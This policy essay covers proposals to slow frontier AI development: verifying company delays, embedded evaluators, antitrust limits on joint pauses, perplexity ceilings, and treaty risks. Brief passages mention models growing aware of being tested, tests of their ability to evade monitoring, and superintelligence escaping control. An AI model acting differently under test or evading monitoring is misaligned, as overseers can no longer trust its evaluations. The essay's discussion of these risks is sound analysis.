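To check this, someone has to know when training ended, who used the model in the following two weeks, and what they used it for. An evaluator could look up the dates, read the usage logs and question the engineers, but the public can't. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for its next model or will see the day training begins.

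The evaluator would have to check dates and also decide whether a project was really safety research. The second task would be harder, because safety research often makes models more useful as well.

Evaluators have also received less access than was promised. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says the companies aren't giving evaluators everything an employee would see, because they have valuable secrets to protect. METR's recent investigation at Anthropic was a compromise. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could reveal whether redactions had affected its findings and publish its overall conclusions about risk, according to METR's summary (reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*). Under those terms, an evaluator could probably announce that a company had broken a pledge but might not be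 able to prove it. METR says the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors are effective only because serious government penalties back them up. Karpf is right, and Amodei's November proposal partly addresses the objection, since it would give the government power to block a model. Until such a law exists, evaluators can put pressure on a developer mainly by embarrassing it. Even so, they address a real problem in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where a team is tempted to cheat because its rivals can't see how careful it is.

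### When rivals agree to hold back

A joint promise to slow down could be illegal even if everybody kept it. The Sherman Act, the main US competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and rivals who agree to delay a better product come close to the conduct Congress meant to ban in 1890. A good motive may not protect them. An engineers' society that barred its members from competing on price argued that such competition would lead to unsafe structures, and the Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978.

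Developers could argue that they were setting safety standards, which courts usually treat more leniently. That argument would work better for a shared test than for a shared limit on capability. Amodei says only that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, describe four versions of a scheme in which developers stop certain work when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. In the first, each developer decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure. In the second, developers agree to pause together. In the third, they share an auditor, and all of them pause if any developer's model fails. In the fourth, the law requires the tests and the pause.

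They name competition law as a major obstacle, especially for the second and third versions, which depend on an agreement between rivals. The law therefore pushes companies toward either separate pledges, which are the easiest to abandon, or legislation. The US Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it doesn't plan to challenge a scheme, but private parties could still sue. Congress could remove that risk with an exemption, but if it has to pass a law anyway, it might as well set the rules itself.

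A September letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) asks the laboratories to jointly negotiate a pacing framework that third parties can verify. The letter says the framework shouldn't replace state, federal or international action, but that the laboratories should start because AI is likely to move faster than governments.

### What six weeks buys

Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, and says it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is now moving more than 100 others. It has fixed over 18,000 internal security issues and built restricted computing clusters to make its models harder to steal.

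The delay will probably have little effect on capabilities. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days.

That figure comes from the project's simulation of AI progress, in which AI increasingly speeds up AI research. The forecasters use it to project how long a particular measure would delay AI from reaching a given level of ability. Many of the inputs are uncertain, so the simulation produces a wide range of results, and the estimate is the middle one. Here they assumed that training stopped for six weeks while research continued. Researchers can keep finding better methods during that time, so the training run that begins in January starts from a stronger position. The estimated delay is only about 5% to 7% of the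 42 days.

Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Amodei accepts the basic point. In a note to his essay, which UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes, he says that smaller-scale research is continuing and will make up for some, but by no means all, of the lost time.

By the same model, the 14-day wait would have a much larger effect, even though it is only a third as long, because it recurs with each new frontier model and slows the research itself. If Anthropic kept to it for as long as AI was accelerating AI research, it would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland expects would postpone the two milestones by about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively.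 That estimate generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

The extra six weeks will have been well worth it if they stop a thief from copying the next model, but they don't add six weeks to the time available for solving alignment.

Slowing down also reduces the United States' lead, although perhaps by less than people assume, because Chinese developers have less to copy when American developers slow down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are 6 to 7 months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods.

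Suppose the lead is 6.5 months and American developers drop to half speed. If China carries on at full speed, it catches up after 13 months. In that time the Americans make 6.5 months of ordinary progress, so safety researchers have gained 6.5 months. If China also slows, to three-quarters of its present speed, it needs 26 months to catch up and the gain is 13 months. (The speeds are invented, and China could also pull ahead by some other route.)

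So the United States could perhaps gain about a year before it had to choose between speeding up and losing its lead. That is close to the low end of the one to two years Amodei hopes for. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years. If he is right, the United States could not slow down for long enough unless China slowed down too. The choice between pledges and a treaty depends more on how hard alignment is than on any detail of the pledges.

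### A limit on prediction

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limits, which laboratories could share, on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, but developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. To pass the first, they would mainly have to show that people could still monitor what the models were doing. OpenAI would use perplexity as its main measure, alongside other tests.

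Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives a probability, p, to each token that actually comes next. Its loss is the average of −ln p, and its perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. According to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code, and GPT-4 about 0.91. If those are natural logarithms, GPT-4 typically gave the right token a probability of

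e^(−0.91) ≈ 40%,

up from 37% for GPT-3.5. Pachocki expects new and unpredictable abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, which corresponds to about 50%. He isn't proposing that range as the ceiling.

A big advantage of a ceiling on loss over a cap on compute is that better algorithms don't weaken it, because it limits the result of training. Compute caps may already be looser than they look. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, so Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ wouldn't have stopped them.

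Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and publishes Anthropic's own figures, but argues that loss alone makes a poor limit. He notes first that loss covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from text. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards and can greatly increase the model's abilities without changing the recorded loss. Kaplan then compares OpenAI's published losses with Anthropic's internal score for general capability.

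| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A ceiling of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. thezvi (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A ceiling set just below GPT-4's loss might therefore have allowed nearly all the progress of those years.

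Kaplan's second objection is that developers could worsen a model's measured perplexity without making the model less capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never uses the letter Z, which might be extremely capable and still predict ordinary text badly. If one token in a thousand contained a Z, and the model gave each of those tokens a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰, its average loss would rise by 100/1,000, or 0.1. That is more than the difference in loss between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. An auditor would spot such a crude trick, but there are presumably subtler ones.

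Kaplan's third objection is that a limit covering only pretraining would lead developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports Anthropic's view that flawed training exercises contributed to some recent incidents. Anthropic's models with more pretraining also show less misalignment in its automated tests, but Kaplan warns that those scores are harder to interpret because the models are increasingly aware of being tested.

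Loss per token is also hard to compare between companies, because their software splits text into tokens differently. Suppose the values of −ln p for one page add up to 500. If one company's software splits the page into 500 tokens, the loss is 1.0, and if another's splits it into 650, the loss is 0.77, although both models predict the page equally well. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, says that Anthropic uses more tokens per word, so a naive limit would affect it first. OpenAI staff replied that this is easy to adjust for. Measuring loss per character would correct for the difference if every company used the same text.

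None of these objections rules out a limit that combines loss with other measures, as OpenAI proposed. Kaplan would add tests of finished models, tests of their ability to evade monitoring, and checks on how much AI is speeding up research. Larsen and colleagues also think a perplexity limit would be useful, though less so than other forms of pacing.

The larger gaps in OpenAI's proposal are institutional. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that OpenAI hasn't said where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that crossed it. The proposal also gives governments no specific role. OpenAI says it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, even though this put it at a real competitive disadvantage and it didn't know whether other laboratories were following comparable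 standards. That uncertainty is a good reason to have someone check what laboratories are doing.

### Promises made in Washington and Paris

Two sets of commitments from autumn 2026 involve governments as well as companies. The table draws on Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) and The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026).

| | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Paris Call for AI Safety and Security |
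|---|---|---|
| Date | 29 September | 9 November |
| Who signed | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, with President Trump | Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft |
| Main promises | Internal safety teams, outside auditors, minimum standards for internal controls | Outside testing "where appropriate", shared alerts about serious incidents |
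| Deadlines | 31 December for teams and auditors, 31 January for the standards | None |
| If a company breaks its promise | No legal penalty under the accord | No legal penalty under the call |

The accord looks stronger than the Paris Call. It covers most of the leading American developers, it has dates, and the government that arranged it can pass laws and buys a great deal of AI. Google, Meta, and the American and Chinese governments stayed out of the Paris Call. But the call includes several countries, so it could more easily grow into an international agreement.

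A company that broke its promise might still lose customers, and investors could sue a listed company that had misled them about its safety work. But a company that openly announced it was dropping a commitment would avoid most of that legal risk.

More importantly, although both documents may make development safer, neither limits how capable a model may be or how fast a company may improve it. A company could do all the auditing and alerting they call for and still improve its models as fast as it can.

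### Who gains from going slower?

Karpf said in September that Amodei was worried, but not enough to postpone Anthropic's initial public offering. The shares began trading on 19 November, after the largest such offering on record. Eleven days later Amodei announced the training delay, and the shares rose 15.9% that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

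Tech Trenches adds that Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors in its October prospectus, and that the company's new products came out as usual. These are fair reasons to doubt that the delay was a great sacrifice, but they don't show that it was fake. As Tech Trenches accepts, a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so Anthropic probably did postpone something. The share price is also poor evidence of motive, because index funds had to buy the stock on the same day.

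Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, replies that Amodei was asking for safety regulation long before he had the power to shape it, and that a company's need for profit doesn't prove its leader cares only about profit. I doubt motives are pure at any of these companies, but motives matter less than what the proposed rules would do.

The more serious charge is regulatory capture, in which an industry ends up steering the rules meant to restrain it. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that rules only companies with large legal teams can follow would let today's leading companies write the rules and shut out newcomers. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) also reports his complaint that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI but none on aligning the officials who would control it.

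Some of Amodei's positions don't fit that charge well. A company trying to capture its regulator would usually want a weak federal law that overrode stricter state laws, and protection from lawsuits for anyone who complied. Amodei opposes both in passages that thezvi quotes. In addition, the waiting period would apply to models that advance the frontier, so at first it would mostly restrict Anthropic and its closest rivals, while a company further behind could catch up.

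Audits, licensed testers and resident evaluators cost about the same for a small developer as for a large one, so they would be a greater burden on a newcomer that reached the frontier. AI companies also know far more than any official about how to measure a model, and will probably influence the tests. Even the argument over perplexity has a commercial side, since OpenAI proposed a measure based on its own code and Anthropic might have looked worse on a carelessly designed version of it. Legislators can take the companies' technical advice and still have someone else set the thresholds.

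### A first step or a substitute?

Voluntary measures can build parts that a binding agreement would need. Embedded evaluators are a less adversarial version of the foreign inspectors that AI Frontiers proposes for American and Chinese laboratories, and companies that have hosted evaluators will know more about hosting inspectors. The 14-day wait will show whether anyone can separate safety research from capability research in practice. Company safety policies also came before the laws that now require them.

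Slowing down first might also help with China. Lifland would have the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that it was serious, and then push hard for an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume, but only as fast as it needed to avoid losing. In an assurance game, a pause that sacrifices progress is better evidence of good faith than a speech. A six-week delay that barely slows research is weak evidence. Chinese state media dismissed Amodei's September plan as an attempt to hold China back.

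Pledges can also take the place of laws, because a government that dislikes regulation can point to them and say the companies are already dealing with the problem. Even a law may change little if it is modelled on what companies already do. According to thezvi, Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law while keeping its own policy as the real one.

The record so far gives some support to both views. Amodei still asks for legislation despite the companies' pledges, and he writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. But as of early December 2026 there is no federal speed limit, and no leading developer has accepted a ceiling that an outsider could enforce. Google's Demis Hassabis supported the September essay, according to Alberto, yet Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

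Voluntary slowing could replace a binding agreement only if a few months' delay were enough to make advanced AI safe, or if companies kept their promises when a rival was about to overtake them. Anthropic's policy says it might not hold back alone in that situation. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be good, because it would bind every American developer at once and rivals would not need to make a deal of doubtful legality. Regulation in the US would still leave China free to continue.

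## Could binding limits be worse than competition?

Only a binding agreement could hold all the leading developers to the same limits, but its opponents also worry about that reach. Some think superintelligence is a fantasy, while others take its danger seriously but still expect a global limit to do more harm than competition would.

### An authority with no rival

A singleton could end contests nobody wants, but Bostrom also explains how one could go wrong. When an ordinary state ruins its economy or oppresses its people, other states may overtake it or intervene, some of its people may leave, and better-run countries give the rest an example to follow. A bad singleton would have no neighbours, so none of these checks would apply. With good enough surveillance and mind-control technology, it might last forever.

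The economist Bryan Caplan reaches a similar conclusion from the history of totalitarian states, in a draft that Econlib (2005) excerpts. Nazi Germany lost a war to its rivals after less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China moved towards a market economy after Mao died. To last, a totalitarian regime needs successors who still believe in it. But to keep up with freer countries, it has to let future leaders see how people live there, which tends to demoralise them. A totalitarian world government would have no freer countries to keep up with. Caplan concludes that the main political danger is movement towards world government, and the main technological danger is anything that makes succession easier.

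In the finished chapter, which Econlib (2008) quotes, Caplan gives a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. This could happen if exaggerated fears of doom become the excuse for uniting the world.

Robin Hanson, in *Beware Competent World Govt*, worries that a world government might decay, cause civilisation to destroy itself or forbid people to settle space. Hanson thinks governments of the present kind would probably run the world too badly to last, so he is more afraid of a competent one with the wrong goal. A world government might become competent through futarchy, a system Hanson invented in which people choose goals and betting markets pick the policies most likely to achieve them. A world futarchy told to preserve itself and keep its residents happy might suppress every rival while a contented humanity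 shrank towards extinction. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that people harmed by a world government couldn't escape it by moving abroad.

An agreement to limit AI training would be much more limited than a world government. Under MIRI's draft, members would keep their own armies, laws and borders, and a Chinese dissident could still move to Canada. *Stable totalitarianism* notes that a regime would first have to dominate a large part of the world and then entrench itself, and judges that this would take several unlikely steps. But a treaty's powers could grow. Inspectors allowed to enter buildings to look for chips could look for other things, and two governments that jointly enforce the rules might find it convenient to protect each other from challengers.

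Caplan's 5% also covers a very long time. If the risk of lasting tyranny were the same every year, it would be about 0.1% over a 20-year halt, and a treaty that made tyranny ten times as likely would raise it to about 1%. The risk probably isn't constant, since surveillance keeps improving. Someone who thinks a halt would lower the risk of extinction by five percentage points should accept the added risk of tyranny, unless they consider lasting tyranny more than five times as bad as extinction. Caplan didn't face this trade-off in 2008, because he saw no clear sign that AI threatened his life more than flying did. Much of the disagreement is therefore about AI rather than tyranny.

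Scher and colleagues admit that an authoritarian government could misuse parts of their agreement, but they fear the race more. They argue that a private company will probably build the first superintelligence with little public oversight, and that if the system does what its owners want, perhaps one to ten people will control the most powerful technology in the world.

This is a good answer to people who expect someone to stay in control of superintelligence. MIRI doesn't expect that, so it bases its own case for a halt on the risk of extinction rather than tyranny. Defenders of competition hope that several countries and companies will reach superintelligence at about the same time and keep one another in check. The answer is weaker if that happens, though nobody knows how long such a balance would last.

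Advanced AI might also solve the succession problem, since AGI systems that could preserve a civilisation's values could also preserve a tyrant's. Assadi adds that life extension might let leaders stay in office indefinitely. A halt would hold back the technology that a permanent tyranny would most need. The worst case would be an authority that stopped everyone else and then built superintelligence itself, because it would combine both dangers Caplan identified.

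### Winning first

Other opponents of a treaty would accept one power setting the rules, as long as that power is a democracy. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) argues that superintelligence will give whoever has it a decisive economic and military advantage. In an interview quoted in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026), he says the stakes include "whether liberal democracy survives". He also argues that China could compete, particularly because American laboratories guard their secrets badly.

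Aschenbrenner calls controlling systems much smarter than people an unsolved but solvable problem. He fears that things could easily go wrong if AI improved very fast, which is partly why he wants a comfortable lead. An online outline of the essay, also titled *Situational Awareness*, lists the institutions he wants: a government-run AGI project with a sane chain of command, a coalition of democracies, and a regime to stop the technology from spreading.

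The Trump administration also aims to win but has dropped most of the rest. GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* reports that the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 treats winning the race as essential to national security and the economy. In September 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme of control", according to Anews' *US ‘totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence’* (2026). In remarks quoted in MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*, Kratsios said prosperity would come from sovereign nations, responsible companies and "free people who refuse to be ruled by fear".

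At a summit in New Delhi in February, Kratsios also warned that regulation in the name of safety could centralise power and lead to "tyrannical control", according to SITA's *Washington odmieta globálne riadenie umelej inteligencie, varuje pred „byrokratickou kontrolou*. The administration doesn't refuse all cooperation. In June a senior State Department official saw possible benefits in working with allies on some security threats, Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reports.

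It is less clear how much regulation Trump would accept at home. AFP's *Trump says US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI* has him opposing "globalist regulation" at the November summit in Shenzhen, while Hindustan Times' *AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled* gives the phrase as "robust regulation". Only the first version leaves room for strict American laws.

A lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses some of it to work on safety. Aschenbrenner would use it that way, but Trump has said that winning would itself help to address the risks, according to the Associated Press's *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* quotes him as saying that the only safeguard the country needs is a "strong and smart" president. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a bigger lead lets a team take more care because the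 team already wants to avoid a disaster, but a government that regards the disaster as a hoax has no reason to slow down, however big its lead.

Critics also doubt the assumptions. Kannegieter (2024) thinks Aschenbrenner's claim that AGI would arrive as early as 2027 needed much more scrutiny. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that describing AI as a struggle for national survival helps bring that struggle about, because governments that see it this way turn to military force and deterrence instead of treating AI as a threat to all of humanity. Nonzero's *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism* adds that sovereignty does not protect America from an engineered pandemic that starts abroad or from a self-replicating cyberweapon.

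How much a country would gain by winning the race is uncertain too. Some analysts fear that AI could cancel an enemy's nuclear deterrent by finding its missile submarines or making a leak-proof missile defence possible. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat such efforts even with a superintelligence behind them. They also cite others who expect spies to erase any lead. If Fearon is right, winning the race would be worth much less than Aschenbrenner supposes. Rendall and colleagues add that, even then, a government that wrongly feared losing its deterrent could be quick to attack in a crisis.

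If one country or a small coalition won the race, the result would also be close to a singleton, because the winner would hold a decisive advantage and decide who else may have the technology. Anyone who fears a global authority should fear this one at least as much, since the losers would have had no part in designing it. Bostrom notes that a singleton agreed on beforehand could share the benefits more fairly than one that resulted from a victory.

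The remaining argument is that a badly checked treaty would restrain democracies more, because secret projects that break it are more likely to come out in open societies. This supports Amodei's objection to a full pause and is a strong reason to refuse a halt that relies on trust, but it is a much weaker reason to refuse one that inspectors can check in both countries.

### Defences instead of bans

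In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, and reject the view of AI behind both the treaty and the race. Researchers may invent a method quickly, but other people have to turn it into products, and hospitals, factories and courts have to reorganise before it changes much. Factory owners took about forty years to get large gains from electric power because they first had to redesign their factories around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to spread through the economy, which would leave time to notice and correct mistakes.

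Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that greater intelligence automatically brings power. People can control a system without fully trusting it if they restrict its permissions, monitor it and keep a way to shut it down. Misuse often depends on context the model doesn't have. A polite business email may be ordinary or the start of a fraud, so protections make more sense in email filters and web browsers than in the model. They think attempts to keep AI in a few hands would be hard to enforce and would make society more fragile, because everyone would depend on the same few companies. If AI is a normal technology, drastic limits designed for superintelligence would make things worse.

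Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, takes the risk from superintelligence more seriously but shares the dislike of central control. *My Techno-Optimism* (2023) proposes "d/acc", where "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential, and "acc" stands for acceleration. Society would speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air, early detection of new diseases, and software with mathematical proofs of its security.

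*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* gives one reason to think this could work. The essay answers Bostrom's suggestion that humanity may one day invent something so destructive that only global surveillance and government could protect civilisation. It argues that dangerous technologies have a range of antidotes, and that an invention may be dangerous only if it arrives before the antidote does. (Bostrom doesn't recommend surveillance lightly. A comment on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* quotes him tying the strength of the case to the probability that such inventions exist.)

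But if the order of inventions matters, slowing AI is one way to get the order right. Scher and colleagues argue that even where defence eventually wins, attackers may have an advantage for a while. Programmers might eventually secure every power grid and hospital, but AI that can attack those systems will probably exist before they finish. Biological weapons may always be cheaper to make than to defend against, and a superintelligence might find kinds of attack that nobody has thought of.

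Suppose defenders need 24 months to prepare for a new form of attack, and that each month in which they are unprepared carries a 3% chance of a catastrophe. The chance of at least one is

1 − 0.97²⁴ ≈ 52%.

If a slowdown delayed the attackers by a year while the defenders kept working, the dangerous period would shrink to 12 months and the chance would fall to 31%. These numbers are invented, but they show why someone who favours defence might also want a slowdown. The benefit depends on defensive work continuing, and a broad ban on AI research might slow both sides equally.

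The slow spread of technology doesn't favour defenders either. A hospital may need ten years to adopt a new computer system, whereas an attacker needs only the model and an internet connection. The AI break-ins of 2026, at Hugging Face and reportedly at the National Security Agency, came well before most organisations had changed how they protect themselves. Both episodes fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view that better ordinary security is urgent, but they count against the idea that slow adoption gives everyone decades to prepare.

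Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger when applied to the economy and the armed forces. Rendall and colleagues cite sceptics who note that even brilliant ideas have to get through procurement and production. If a superintelligence needed years to build new factories and had no quicker route to power, other people would have years to respond.

### What a year of waiting costs

About 62 million people die each year. If advanced AI could cure most diseases, each year without it would mean millions of preventable deaths. Amodei trained as a biologist, hoping to find treatments for diseases that had affected his family, and moved to AI in 2014 because he thought it would become the best way to speed up that work. He also expects AI to reduce poverty substantially.

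A simple comparison shows when waiting is worth the price. Let Δ be the amount by which a halt lowers the probability of extinction, T its length in years, and f the share of deaths that advanced AI would prevent. About 8.2 billion people are alive. If we count only their lives, a halt saves more people than it costs when

Δ × 8.2 billion > T × f × 62 million, or Δ > 0.76% × T × f.

The table applies this to a ten-year halt that cuts the risk in half.

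| Risk of extinction without a halt | Lives the halt saves on average | AI would prevent a tenth of deaths (62 million lost by waiting) | AI would prevent all deaths (620 million lost by waiting) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 41 million | Build now | Build now |
| 10% | 410 million | Wait | Build now |
| 25% | 1,025 million | Wait | Wait |

People who work on AI disagree across much of this range. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. They also cite Amodei's estimate of a 10% to 25% chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe. Two people who both put the risk at 10% can still disagree about a halt if one expects AI to end ageing and the other expects somewhat better drugs.

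The comparison slightly overstates the case against waiting, because AI would provide no cures if it killed everyone. More importantly, f should count only the benefits that a halt would prevent. Under MIRI's draft, people could keep using existing models and developing AI for drug discovery. If those produced most of the medical benefit, f would be small, but the exemptions would save far fewer lives if the greatest advances needed general intelligence.

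The same method gives an estimate of how long to wait. Suppose the risk starts at 20%, and safety research cuts the remaining risk by a tenth each year. The first year of waiting lowers the risk by 2 percentage points, the second by 1.8, and so on. Waiting another year stops being worthwhile after about nine years if AI would prevent every death, or after about 31 years if it would prevent a tenth of deaths. In either case, a halt with no review would continue after waiting had stopped being worthwhile.

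An average also leaves out large differences between people. Someone aged 80 in a rich country has roughly a 5% chance of dying within a year, and someone aged 20 about 0.1%. If AI could save both of them, and each cared only about their own survival, the older person would accept a year's delay only if it cut the risk from AI by more than about five percentage points, while the younger person would accept it for a cut of about a tenth of a point.

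Economic losses matter less than deaths, unless we put a low dollar value on a life. In 2008 Caplan used a standard figure of $10 million per life. At that value, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth $820 trillion, or about eight years of the world's output. At $1 million per life, it is worth less than one year's output. Economic losses and deaths also overlap, because a long halt that kept poor countries poor would kill people through bad food, water and medical care.

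Counting future people usually favours waiting, because extinction would prevent all of them from living and a delay would not. *The Time of Perils* (2025) cites Bostrom's suggestion that our supercluster of galaxies could hold 10²³ human beings. With numbers like that, almost any reduction in risk justifies almost any delay. But the paper explains that this depends on later centuries being safe. If the risk of extinction stays high, humanity will probably die out fairly soon whatever happens with AI.

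The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about one in six. If every century were that dangerous, humanity could expect to survive about five more centuries. At today's rate of roughly 130 million births a year, that is about 65 billion future people. Including them in the first row of the table raises the average number of lives saved from 41 million to about 370 million. That is enough to justify waiting if AI would prevent a tenth of deaths, but not if it would prevent all of them.

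All of this assumes that a halt lowers the risk, but a bad one could raise it. If an agreement collapsed after ten years, when algorithms were better and chips more plentiful, the race that followed might be faster and less careful than the present one. Secret projects might also have overtaken the companies that obeyed the rules. Δ would then be negative, and the wait would have brought no benefit. A government that doubts its inspectors should worry more about this than about losing a few years' growth.

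### Keeping an authority small

People who disagree about whether to have a treaty could still agree that any treaty should be hard to abuse. Scher and colleagues mention multilateral control, narrowly defined powers and transparency as safeguards against domestic abuse, but give few details.

A treaty could let inspectors count chips and check training runs without letting them read customers' data or researchers' private messages. The power to grant exemptions needs at least as much care. In MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body can let chosen projects exceed the training limit, so that person would have a large say in who owns the most capable AI. Publishing every exemption with reasons, and letting other members challenge it, would make favouritism harder. The treaty could also forbid the authority from building its own advanced AI.

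In a January 2025 essay on d/acc, Buterin proposes a design that would remove favouritism almost completely. Large AI chips would keep running only if three international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties, all approved every week. The approval would cover every chip or none, so officials couldn't shut down a critic's data centre and leave a friend's running. He intends the design for an emergency in which the world wants to cut its computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. But any one of the bodies could stop all the chips by refusing to approve, which would give it bargaining power.

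Whether a veto protects people from the authority depends on what happens when members disagree. MIRI's draft has no end date, and the United States and China can each block a change, so either could keep the halt going even if the rest of the world wanted it to end. If the limits expired every five years unless members renewed them, a veto would let one country end the halt. An expiry date protects against a permanent authority but also helps anyone preparing to race.

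Suppose three bodies must all approve a renewal every five years, and each has a 90% chance of doing so. The halt passes its first four renewals with probability

0.9¹² ≈ 28%,

compared with 66% if only one body had to approve. On the other hand, if each body had an independent 10% chance of falling under the control of somebody who wanted to abuse the system, and abuse required all three, the chance would be one in a thousand instead of one in ten. The same safeguards that make a tyranny unlikely make a long halt unlikely too.

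Negotiators could ease the conflict by treating the powers separately. The training limit could continue until a large majority voted to lift it, so that no single country could end or preserve it. The more intrusive powers, such as interviewing researchers or searching buildings, could expire every few years unless several bodies renewed them. Some verification would then lapse if members quarrelled, but governments would still have satellites, sales records and their own spies. The loss of safety would depend on how many violations the interviews and searches had been catching.

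### Who may choose for humanity?

The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic told the Security Council in September 2026 that no single actor should dominate AI, and they urged international cooperation, according to Anews. Kratsios, by contrast, told the Council that Americans' elected representatives should decide for Americans, and that other countries should do the same for their own people.

Kratsios's principle is attractive because people can vote out a legislature but not a global regulator. It works well for harms that stay within one country. But a superintelligence that escaped control in California would endanger people in Nigeria, who have no vote in American elections. A halt agreed between the United States and China would also affect Nigerians without giving them a say, since it might delay a malaria cure. The two countries together have about a fifth of the world's people, and only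 one of their governments faces competitive elections. In February, António Guterres said that AI's future can't be decided by "a handful of countries" or a few billionaires, according to The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*.

The UN is the obvious place to hear from everyone else. It now holds an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* calls the dialogue a milestone but notes that not all countries support it. The UN also has a 40-member expert panel on AI, which SITA compares to the UN's climate science panel. According to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), China is not opposed to international oversight within the UN. AFP reports that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, calls the lack of global governance an "enormous risk". But none of these bodies can bind a developer, and many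 of the governments taking part don't answer to their own people.

No procedure could get the consent of everyone affected, because some people want superintelligence soon and others never want it. One reason to require less consent for a halt than for building superintelligence is that people can end a halt and try the technology later, but they might never be able to undo a superintelligence. That is a good reason for a temporary halt, but not for one that nobody could lift, which would be as irreversible as superintelligence. Even for a temporary halt, the reason gets weaker the longer the halt lasts, because someone who dies of cancer in its eighth year can't try the technology later.

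A treaty could at least require more than two signatures, by taking effect only once its members have both most of the world's AI chips and two-thirds of its people. China and India together have just over a third of the world's population, so the treaty couldn't start without at least one of them, and the United States couldn't impose it with a few rich allies. But this rule would still treat a dictator's signature as the consent of everyone the dictator rules.
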